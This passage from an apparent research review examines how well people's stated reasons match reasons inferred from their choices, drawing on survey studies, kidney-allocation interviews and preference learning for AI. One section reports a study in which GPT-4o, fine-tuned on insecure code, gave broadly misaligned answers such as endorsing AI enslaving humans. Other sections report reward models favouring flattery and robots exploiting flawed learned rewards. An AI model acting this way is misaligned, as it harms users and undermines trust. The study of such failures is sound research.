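| Rent | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Size | 30% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Garden | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Ann and Ben both know that rent matters most to them and the garden least, so each has a correlation of 0.98 on the first measure. They get the lowest possible score on the second because their statements reverse the differences between them. Ben says he cares more about rent than Ann says she does, but he cares less, and their statements about size and the garden are reversed in the same way. Knowing what nearly everyone wants improves a person's score on the first measure but not on the second.

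Fourteen choices are also too few to measure anyone's weights precisely. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, and even their average correlations were only 0.59 to 0.65. Real people's correlations were close to that, and the difference was statistically significant only for homes. The gap was clearer when comparing predicted choices, since the stated and fitted weights predicted different choices in 14–17% of cases for real people and 6–7% for simulated ones. People therefore made real mistakes about their weights, but far fewer than a correlation of 0.5 suggests.

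Part of the imprecision arises because the software compensates for having so few choices by pulling each person's estimated weights towards the group's. As a result, someone who based their decisions on one attribute appears to have used several. About 8% of participants said that a single attribute had determined more than 70% of their decision, but the highest estimated weight for anyone was 70.18%. Asking people to make more choices would measure their weights better, but it may also change how they decide.

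### Attributes that people say they ignored

A simpler question is which attributes people ignored. Economists call this attribute non-attendance, and it matters to them because they use choice surveys to estimate how much people would pay for things like shorter journeys or cleaner water. They can ask people which attributes they ignored ("stated" non-attendance) or estimate this from their choices ("inferred" non-attendance).

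*Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies* (Hess and Hensher, 2010) compared stated and inferred reasons for 205 travellers in Sydney. Each traveller chose sixteen times between their current route and two imaginary ones, which differed in time in free-flowing traffic, time in slow traffic, variability of travel time, running costs and tolls. Afterwards the travellers said which of these they had ignored.

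People who said they had ignored an attribute still gave it some weight in their choices, on average. The average weight should have been zero if they had really ignored it, but for all five attributes it was clearly different from zero. Those who said they ignored tolls gave them a little over a third of the weight that others did, and for running costs the figure was about half. For variability and time in free-flowing traffic, the two groups hardly differed. Hess and Hensher suggest that some people may have meant only that an attribute was less important to them, or may have ignored it in some of the sixteen choices but not in others.

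They then estimated each traveller's weights and classified an attribute as ignored if its weight was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The last column below is the number of people who would fall into both groups if the two classifications were independent.

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Choices suggest they ignored it | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 26 | 32 | 6 | 4.1 |
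| Time in slow traffic | 32 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Running costs | 59 | 11 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Tolls | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Variability | 61 | 60 | 19 | 17.9 |

For variability, the two methods give almost identical totals but mostly identify different people, and the overlap is barely larger than chance would produce. A researcher who compared only the totals would think the methods agreed.

Hess and Hensher found that their inferred groups had weights close to zero and took this as a sign that the inferred classification may be more accurate. But they had formed the groups from the same choices, so weights close to zero are unsurprising. They also call their cut-off for "too uncertain" rather arbitrary. The table therefore shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is right.

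### Doctors choosing medicines

Statements about ignored attributes can still contain useful information. In *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013) asked 571 Norwegian doctors to choose between two medicines for an imaginary 50-year-old woman newly diagnosed with a chronic condition. Each doctor made twelve choices and then said which of the five attributes they had ignored.

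Hole and colleagues did not assume that these statements were true. In their model, each doctor has some probability of ignoring each attribute, and that probability can differ for doctors who said they had ignored it. The first three columns of figures below cover all the doctors. The last two come from the version of the model that uses the doctors' statements.

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Inferred, if all who attend share the same weights | Inferred, if weights vary | Probability, doctors who said so | Probability, other doctors |
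|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 23% | 37% | 8% | 50% | 3% |
| Effectiveness | 9% | 22% | 8% | 22% | 6% |
| Cost to the patient | 25% | under 1% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Patient's preference | 16% | 25% | 20% | 79% | 13% |
| Doctor's experience with it | 26% | 27% | 3% | 53% | 3% |

Adding the doctors' statements about which attributes they had ignored made the model fit their choices considerably better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. For total cost, the patient's preference and the doctor's experience, doctors who said they had ignored the attribute were much more likely to have done so. But a doctor who said they had ignored total cost had only an even chance of having ignored it.

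Stated and inferred reasons differ most on the cost to the patient. A quarter of the doctors said they had ignored it, but their choices suggest that almost none had. Hole and colleagues suggest that doctors may have wanted to signal that cost was not their main concern. If so, some of them may have known that cost had influenced them but been unwilling to say so.

The inferred rates also depend heavily on the model. The estimated share of doctors who ignore total cost is 37% if the model assumes that all doctors who consider cost care about it equally, but 8% if it allows some to care more than others. The first model can't represent a doctor who cares only a little about cost, so it tends to classify that doctor as ignoring it.

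### A zero weight and an ignored attribute

No amount of choice data can distinguish a person who ignores an attribute from one who considers it but doesn't care about it. Suppose one woman never reads the size column in a list of flats, while another reads it but is indifferent to size. In a weighted sum, leaving size out gives the same score as multiplying it by zero, so if the two women weigh everything else the same way, they will make the same choice from every possible pair.

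The same problem appears in the model of the doctors. Let *a* be the probability that someone attends to an attribute, and *β* the weight they give it if they do. The probability of their choices is then

$$P = a \cdot P(\text{choices} \mid \beta) + (1-a) \cdot P(\text{choices} \mid 0)$$

If *β* is zero, the two terms contain the same probability and *a* cancels out. People who attend to an attribute but don't care about it would therefore make the same choices as people who ignore it. Hole and colleagues note this limit, but it did not affect their results because all five attributes mattered to the doctors who attended to them.

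A small weight is hard to distinguish from zero in practice. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.1 and chooses between two flats that are three points apart in size and otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she takes the larger one 57% of the time. An analyst would need about 350 such choices to have an 80% chance of showing that she isn't choosing at random, but surveys typically collect between ten and twenty.

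The two women would explain their choices to a friend differently. One would say she hadn't noticed the size, and the other that she had noticed and didn't mind. If an estate agent later pointed out that a flat was tiny, the first woman might change her mind, but the second would not.

When people say they "ignored" or "considered" an attribute, they can oversimplify how they chose. In *Joint use of attribute importance rankings and non-attendance data in choice experiments*, Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe (2016) asked people in Lebanon about shawarma sandwiches that differed in price, size, convenience and food safety certification. All participants ranked the attributes by importance, including people who had said they ignored several. Chalak and colleagues take this as a sign that people do consider attributes they say they ignored. Their estimates improved when they used either the rankings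 or the statements, and improved most when they used both.

### How often researchers check

Most researchers who run choice surveys do not check whether respondents ignored some of the attributes. In *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026) found 70 choice experiments published in six leading environmental economics journals between 2021 and 2025. By their count, 48 never mentioned the problem and only five included it in the analysis.

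Hindsley and colleagues argue that ignoring cost can distort estimates of what people would pay. Economists calculate willingness to pay by dividing the weight on an attribute by the weight on money. If some people ignored the price, the average weight on money is too small, and the other attributes look more valuable than they are. In an earlier review of 32 articles they describe, an average of 30% of participants did not attend to cost, but the figure ranged from 0% to 78%.

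Hindsley and colleagues also reanalysed two older surveys, using a model in which some people weigh every attribute and the rest weigh none. In a survey about restoring a bay in Florida, about a quarter of participants fell into the second group, and estimates of what people would pay for the improvements dropped by 15–20%. In a survey about fishing trips, 45% fell into the second group, and the estimated value of being allowed to keep more fish rose by 14–27% for three kinds of fish and dropped by 26% for a fourth.

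These changes show that the choice of model matters, but it is doubtful that 45% of the anglers ignored everything. The model gives everyone in the first group the same weights, as the simpler model of the doctors did, so anglers with weak or unusual preferences may have been placed in the second group. Hindsley and colleagues acknowledge that non-attendance is easy to confuse with differences in taste, and recommend more complex models where this is a concern.

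### Deciding who should get a kidney

Some researchers hope to build AI systems that help allocate scarce kidneys according to the public's moral views, learned from people's choices between imaginary patients. The usual approach is to fit a weighted sum to the choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with twenty Americans to find out whether this matches how people say they decide. Each participant made three choices between patients and explained their reasons.

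Half of them described thresholds or other rules that do not fit a simple weighted sum. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Many dismissed small differences between patients, even in attributes they considered important. Four people changed their opinions during the discussion, and six were unsure of their decisions.

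Someone with a five-year threshold would see no difference between patients who have waited one and four years, but a large difference between patients who have waited four and seven. A weighted sum treats both gaps as three years, so it will give waiting time a moderate weight, which is wrong for both comparisons. If the researcher then asks how much waiting time mattered, the person has no accurate answer. Thresholds could also explain some of the results from Sydney. A driver who pays attention to tolls only when they are high might say she ignored them, and her fitted weight for tolls would be low but not zero.

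The interviews show how people describe their decisions, but not whether the descriptions are right. Each participant made only three choices, too few for Keswani and colleagues to estimate separate weights for the six attributes they used. Having to explain each decision may also have led some participants to follow rules they would not otherwise have followed.

Two of the three comparisons came from an earlier study with many more choices, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants decided 60 cases in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some cases were repeated in every session. In the larger of the study's two experiments, people were almost perfectly consistent about the easy cases. In the three difficult ones, they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time, and only five of the 52 participants never did so in any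 repeated case. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer, and they changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This suggests that they were inconsistent because the choices were close, rather than because they were careless.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

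| Models compared (weighted sums) | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 82.7% |
| Different people | 77.7% |
| Simulated person who always follows one fixed rule, different sessions | 89.3% |

In Boerstler and colleagues' study, two models of the same person agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people. Models of a simulated person whose rule never changed still disagreed in 10.7% of cases, because 60 choices aren't enough to determine the rule. This accounts for more than half of the 17.3% disagreement for real people, without any day-to-day change in their criteria. The study did not compare its models with anyone's stated reasons, but if fitted weights vary this much between sessions, a person could describe her criteria perfectly and still appear to be wrong in a study that did.

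### When the two sources agree

Stated and inferred reasons agree best when the chooser and the analyst use the same short list of attributes, and those attributes vary separately. Many real choices don't meet these conditions. For example, someone comparing two chatbot answers does not see a table of scores for length, tone and accuracy, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of what influences them when the attributes are less explicit. Their correlation of 0.80 therefore can't be used to estimate how well raters know why they preferred an answer. The matches that Movva and colleagues found between their features and raters' explanations come from more realistic choices, but are a much less strict test.

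The question also has to suit the way the person decided. Asking for percentages works for someone who weighs attributes against one another, but someone who used a threshold needs a chance to say so. "Did you ignore the toll?" is ambiguous if the person ignored it in half of the choices, and Hess and Hensher recommend asking after each choice. Hole and colleagues warn that asking that often could change how people choose.

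People must also be willing to answer honestly. Renters have little reason to hide that they care about kitchens, but the doctors may have had a reason to play down the cost to patients. Morris and colleagues expect similar difficulties where social biases affect a choice. It is also hard to know whose account to trust. Accuracy in Morris and colleagues' experiments ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits they measured, including reasoning ability and how much insight people believed they had, reliably predicted it.

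Finally, people's choices and their stated reasons should cover the same period, because the choices are less steady. When Cash and Oppenheimer repeated their housing study a day or two later, the weights people stated had an average correlation of 0.76 with those from the first session, compared with 0.47 for the weights fitted to their choices. Much of the instability came from people applying their preferences inconsistently.

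Fitted weights predicted choices better than stated weights did, but most of their advantage disappeared on choices that the researchers had not used to estimate them. Fitted weights from the first session predicted 93% of the choices in that session, and stated weights predicted 82%. For the choices in the second session, the figures were 84% and 82%, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The stated weights were helped somewhat by people's choices, which the calculation used to work out which level of each attribute they liked best. Participants had said how much the size of a home mattered to them, but not whether they wanted a large one.

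## Whether inferred criteria hold in new cases

The weights that Cash and Oppenheimer fitted in one session predicted 84% of the choices in the next, but both sessions offered the same kinds of homes. Analysts often want to predict choices that differ from the ones they studied. For example, a letting agency may expand into a city where the large flats are noisy, and people will ask a chatbot questions that never came up in its training.

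An analyst can test an inferred criterion in two ways. A held-out test uses cases from the same source as the original data that were not used for fitting. A separation test uses cases in which considerations that used to go together no longer do, such as size and quiet in pair 5.

Suppose the larger flat is also the quieter one in 95% of the pairs an agency shows. The woman cares only about quiet, but she makes mistakes and takes the noisier flat 15% of the time. Two rules would then have these scores:

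| Rule | Held-out pairs predicted | Pairs predicted where size and quiet conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the quieter" | 85% | 85% |
| "Take the larger" | 81.5% | 15% |

An analyst who considered only size would see a score of 81.5% and could reasonably blame the other 18.5% on the chooser's mistakes. Even an analyst who compared the size rule with the quietness rule could tell them apart only by the one pair in twenty where they disagree. If the larger flat were always quieter, the two rules would tie in any held-out test, however large.

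Held-out tests are still good at exposing coincidences. In one experiment by Clifford and colleagues, half of the thirty principles a language model proposed applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training pairs. On average, the principles were right on 88% of the training pairs they applied to, but only 59% of the unseen ones.

### Grue and quus

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to show how general this problem is. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds not examined before that date. Holding some emeralds back for testing would not help, because any emerald examined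 today is also both green and grue.

Whether "green" or "grue" looks simpler depends on the language a person starts with. Our definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so the date is not a good reason to reject "grue". Goodman argued that people rightly rely on the words they have used successfully for such predictions before. An analyst who prefers "quiet" to some contrived alternative likewise draws on experience with other people.

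In 1982 Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version of this problem. The "quus" of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 would have given the same answers whether they meant "plus" or "quus". Kripke's sceptic argues that even that person can't tell which they meant, because any instructions they remember giving themselves would also need interpreting.

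People's preferences often change at some threshold, whereas nobody really adds by "quus", the invented rule that matches addition only for small numbers. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants ignored time on the waiting list until it reached five years. A woman might choose the quieter of two flats if the rent is $3,000 or less, but the larger one if it is higher, because she would then need to share. An analyst who had seen her choose only between cheap flats couldn't dismiss this rule as contrived.

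### A list of principles is not yet a decision rule

Language models can now list the criteria behind a set of choices as principles, but Clifford and colleagues argue that such a list doesn't determine what to do in a new case. They divide the process into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles after reading pairs of answers. An annotator applies each principle to each pair and either votes for one answer or marks the principle as not applicable. An executor turns the principles into a verdict. One language model often fills all three roles, which makes it easy to overlook how much the verdict depends on the executor.

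Suppose the woman's list is "take the quieter flat", "take the larger flat" and "take the flat with a balcony". Flat A is quieter, while flat B is larger and has a balcony. A majority vote picks B. If the first principle has been the most accurate so far, an executor that follows the most accurate applicable principle picks A. A language model might pick either, depending on how much quieter A is and how much the model assumes people care about balconies. All three procedures follow the list, because it doesn't specify how to resolve the conflict.

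Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters with six language models and three collections of preferences (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena). They selected thirty principles for each combination of model and collection and gave the same principles to several executors. They then repeated the experiment with refined principles, which a model had rewritten. The table shows averages for unseen pairs.

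| Executor | Choices reproduced, original principles | Choices reproduced, refined principles | Agreement with model judge, original | Agreement with model judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
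| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Guessing would reproduce 50% of the choices, so none of these systems comes close to fully accounting for the raters' preferences. With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so this rate and their overall accuracies imply that both were right on about 49% of pairs and both were wrong on 24%. The judge alone was right on 15%, and the vote alone on 11%.

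After refinement, the majority vote and the judge were both right on 54% of choices, but the share that both got wrong was still 24%. The clearer principles helped the majority vote catch up with the judge but did not help with the choices that neither could reproduce. Those choices may depend on criteria missing from the lists, or some raters may have chosen almost at random.

Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge's lead when using the original principles came partly from its own preferences. When a principle is vague, or two principles conflict, a model can fall back on its existing beliefs about what makes a good answer. This makes the constitution look better than it is. It also makes the result hard to apply to new cases, because someone reading the constitution can't see what the judge added.

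Replacing the judge with a decision tree would make every step visible, but some simple rules require a very large tree. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 16,384 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles exactly. A tree that checks 30 principles in order and follows the first one that applies needs only 61. Keeping a tree small enough to read therefore favours rules that follow the first applicable principle, even if people's choices depend on many weak considerations at once.

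In these held-out tests, cases where principles conflict come closest to a separation test, because how the executor combines the principles hardly matters when they all favour the same answer. The choice of executor would probably matter more if conflicts were more common, but we can't tell how much more from the average agreement of 73% or 78%.

### Different readings of the same principle

The votes also depend on which model applies the principle. Clifford and colleagues took ten of the original principles from each of the six models and had every model apply all sixty.

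| | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, original principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, refined principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Same model, run again | 87.0% | 80.5% |

The second column covers only pairs where both models classified the principle as applicable. Refinement made almost no difference to the results in that column. Adding conditions to a principle can make it more precise but also harder to apply. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounted for most of the fall in the first column.

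Much of this disagreement may not come from models reading the principles differently, because a model disagreed with its own earlier vote 19.5% of the time and switching models added only about eight points. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78–80% of votes, nearly as often as a model agreed with itself. The smaller models lowered the average agreement, and stronger models might agree more. Still, a principle is hard to treat as a fixed explanation if the same model applies it differently about one time in five, because its wording hasn't determined what it requires.

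### Features that accompany what people value

Researchers can run a separation test most easily when they know the true criteria, which usually requires simulated preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated three tasks for a robot arm: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They trained a reward model for each task on 52,326 comparisons generated by a known reward function. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

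| Task | Learned reward correct on held-out pairs | Success, robot trained on true reward | Success, robot trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient from the front in nearly all the movements in the data. Moving it closer to the mouth therefore also moved it toward the back of the patient's head, and the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction. This worked until the spoon reached the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head.

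In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored an average of 277 points by that measure, while the one that fed patients properly scored 124. Training had found high-scoring behaviour, but it scored highly only because the reward model was wrong, as can happen in RLHF. Held-out pairs are a random sample of the old data, so testing on them rarely exposes such errors.

Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant features, such as joint speed, greatly improved the reaching robot's behaviour. They also report that better scores on held-out pairs sometimes went with worse behaviour. Such failures can also occur without learning from comparisons. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent rewarded for getting the coin can learn to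 run to the right instead.

Language models learn accompanying features too. Besides length, reward models have favoured keywords and flattery regardless of quality, according to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A feature that people don't care about can gain weight because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with a feature they do care about. A larger sample from the same source has the same imbalance and correlation. Balancing the averages removes only the first cause, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes.

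The argument does not hold if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes and the features vary separately, because unlimited data would then reduce the weight on an irrelevant feature to zero. Real choices depart from the model, so an irrelevant feature that is correlated with what people value can improve predictions by compensating for the model's errors.

Moya and colleagues ran a separation test in which a small language model recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a random element for each hotel determined which was better. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, were associated with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. To correct for this, they added "ties", pairs of hotels that differed only in those seven fields, with the winner chosen at random. The model was right 74.6% of the time with 500 ties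 picked at random and 92.1% of the time with the 500 ties on which the original model's scores differed most.

The method worked because the researchers already knew which fields were irrelevant. Someone studying real travellers would have to decide whether the travellers care about a building's age itself or only about other things that correlate with it.

### Small errors in the model of behaviour

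An inferred criterion can also fail because the analyst was slightly wrong about how people turn their goals into actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that some very small errors of this kind can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function.

One of their theorems concerns the discount factor, and the example of the man who walks home through the park shows why it holds. The table compares his true rewards with two other reward functions produced by potential shaping, one with a very high potential for the park and one with a very low potential. The direct route is worth 6 under all three.

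| | True rewards | Potential of 1,000 | Potential of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to park | 2 | 902 | −898 |
| Park to home | 5 | −995 | 1,005 |
| Total through the park, discount factor 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Total through the park, discount factor 0.89 | 6.45 | 16.45 | −3.55 |

With an assumed discount factor of 0.9, all the columns imply the same behaviour, so an analyst has no reason to prefer one to another. But if the man's discount factor is really 0.89, the second column implies that he almost always goes through the park and the third that he almost never does. With larger potentials, a smaller error would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

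They also prove that small errors in observing behaviour can lead an analyst to infer the wrong preferences. Someone who takes the larger of two flats 50.5% of the time has the opposite preference to someone who takes it 49.5% of the time, but an analyst could easily mistake one for the other. By contrast, a mistake about how erratic people are changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not the order of the inferred preferences.

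These theorems describe the worst case. Rewards such as gaining 902 units of pleasure from walking to a park and losing 995 on leaving it are unrealistic for almost everyone, and an analyst who ruled them out would avoid the largest errors in the table. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards could help, as long as the true ones remain among them. Their measure of error also ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts the two nearly indifferent people as complete opposites, although neither would lose much by getting the other's flat. The results show that a nearly correct model of behaviour doesn't guarantee a nearly correct account of someone's goals, but they don't show how large the errors usually are.

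Analysts can also be wrong about which options a person had. An agency might assume that the woman turned down a quiet flat on its website when she never scrolled far enough to see it. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier research found that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Broad lessons from narrow data

Besides learning the wrong criterion, as in the examples so far, a model can learn something much broader than its training data required. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests, so it had learned the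 task as judged by a held-out test.

The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence, for example, or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

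The training examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and a broader lesson, "be the kind of assistant that harms people". Nothing in the data distinguished the two, and the model's answers to other questions partly matched the broader lesson. Betley and colleagues describe a later study that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active in unrelated conversations.

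As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was the same, but the new requests suggested a different reason for writing it. The researchers hypothesise that a model learns from the assistant's apparent intention as well as from the content of its answers.

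These models learned from examples of what to write, not from people's choices between options, so the result isn't a direct test of preference learning. Most of their answers were unaffected, and misaligned answers were more common when a question's format resembled that of the training data. A rater's choices could teach a model something equally unexpected, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would.

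### Whether true reasons would do better

One remedy is to find out people's real reasons and use those instead. Knowing that the woman wants quiet, for example, should be enough to predict her choice in pair 5.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this idea with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. In the test the colours were swapped. Some reward models learned only from comparisons, while others also received the reason "the cube is larger". The method divides the model's internal description of a movement into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the matching part to explain the preference. These are the results for models that learned from images:

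| Task, with colours swapped | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

A model trained only on pulling had evidently learned to judge by colour, since it was wrong about nearly every pair once the colours changed. Training on all four tasks together helped, because no single colour fits them all, and adding the reason helped further. Adding the reason helped less consistently when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. In the four-task version, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.3% for picking up a cube but lowered it from 90.7% to 86.0% for pulling one.

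The researchers also varied the number of comparisons in a version with two tasks and numerical descriptions, and found that additional choices were more useful with reasons. Models that did not use reasons in this way soon stopped improving on the swapped colours, while the full method reached 91.3% accuracy on picking up cubes with 2,000 comparisons per task.

But a program supplied these reasons, and every one was true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be unreliable. The simulated chooser also applied "the cube is larger" in every case. Even a person who reports their reasons accurately differs from the simulated chooser in ways that affect prediction.

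People don't always act on their reasons. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues sometimes changed their answers to the difficult kidney cases. Suppose the woman, choosing between two flats, decides based on quiet in 80% of cases, but in the other 20% she is tired and takes whichever flat is listed first. If the order is random, her true reason predicts 90% of her choices. A model that also uses the time of day and the order of the list could do better, although the order isn't one of her reasons. A website designed to predict her clicks should use that model, but an assistant choosing a flat for her should ignore the order, even though this makes it worse at predicting what she would have clicked on.

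Reasons also have exceptions that people don't mention. If the woman says she wants quiet and an agent finds her a silent basement without windows, she will probably refuse it. She does want quiet, but she had been comparing ordinary flats and hadn't thought to add "as long as there is daylight". An assistant that applied her words literally would do worse than one that had only learned to recommend flats like those she had taken before.

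The refined principles in the study by Clifford and colleagues show how such exceptions accumulate. One is to prefer concrete details about features unless the user wants a short or simple answer. Another is to favour practical steps unless the user asked for general concepts. The model added these conditions after seeing pairs on which an earlier version had failed, so they deal with problems that had already appeared. A list of past failures would not include the basement until somebody had offered her one. She may also not know what she would say about some future flats, in which case there is no complete rule in her mind for an analyst to recover.

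Strandberg's experiment with altered political answers suggests that an invented reason can sometimes predict later choices better than the true one. In such cases, an analyst who found the real reason for someone's original answer would explain that answer correctly but predict the person's later choices less accurately than if they had used the invented reason.

This also affects how to interpret pair 5. Suppose the woman took her first four flats out of habit, told her friend "I wanted quiet", and then chose the small quiet flat. Quiet might explain only the last choice, but an analyst would naturally conclude that it explained all five. Researchers could check this by offering pair 5 to many people with the same record of choices and asking only half of them for their reasons beforehand. If those who were asked took the quiet flat more often, then giving a reason would have affected the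 choice meant to test that reason.

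## What can be added to choice data

Asking people for their reasons would add their own explanations to the record of their choices, and then offering them pair 5 would add a comparison that separates rival criteria. Analysts can also add assumptions about how people think, or measure how long each choice takes. These additions resolve different ambiguities, and some provide no information about reasons.

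### Assumptions about how people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means an analyst has to assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Assuming people are roughly rational rules out the anti-rational accounts, but gives the wrong answer about someone who often yields to temptation.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for temptation and false beliefs. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. In the model, a delay of *d* steps divides the value of a meal by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 and, with no delay, the donuts are worth 6 and the café meal 10. When Alice is three steps from the shop and five from the café, the donuts are worth 1.5 to her and the café meal 1.67, so she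 heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the donuts are worth 6 and the café meal, still two steps away, is worth 3.3, so she eats the donuts.

Evans and colleagues gave the model three journeys in which the same person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as a random error. Since 0.59 is not much better than even, assuming temptation mostly added a second possible explanation. It also did not settle what a person believed. Another character, Beth, takes a long route to the café, perhaps to avoid the donuts, or perhaps because she was heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

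*Human irrationality* reports that treating a systematically irrational person as if they only made random mistakes can give worse results than making no inference, although getting just the type of irrationality right helped considerably. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), however, gives conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate's worst cases are compatible with this result because they fall outside those conditions.

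*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a model can fit behaviour perfectly even when its assumptions are wrong, so facts from outside the choice data are safer than assumptions. For example, if a player serving in a match wants only to win, the analyst knows the rewards and can infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

### Choosing the next comparison

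If the analyst assumes that the woman is trying to get a flat she likes, the analyst can work out in advance how much her choice between two flats is likely to reveal about her rule. Suppose the size rule, the quiet rule and equal weighing are equally likely at first. Each rule gives a probability that she will take flat A, and from these probabilities the analyst can calculate how much her choice would reduce the uncertainty about the rule, on average. This reduction is measured in bits and can be at most one bit for a choice between two flats.

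| Pair | Chance of A: size rule | Chance of A: quiet rule | Chance of A: equal weighing | Bits expected at first | Bits expected after she takes B in pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 5 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| A is six points larger and two points noisier | over 99% | 12% | 88% | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Pair 5 is the best opening question of the three. If she takes the quiet flat, the size rule is nearly ruled out. Asking about the third pair is then more useful than repeating pair 5, because the quiet rule and equal weighing predict different choices there. Wojtowicz and colleagues name this kind of adaptive selection as a next step for their own method.

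The calculation covers only the rules on the analyst's list, so a preference for dark flats could still pass for a preference for quiet ones.

Some ambiguities remain whichever options people are offered, because they concern how people perceive results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trial and error which option works best. Suppose one option works half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, so it seems to work 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time, so nobody who sees only their actions can tell them apart.

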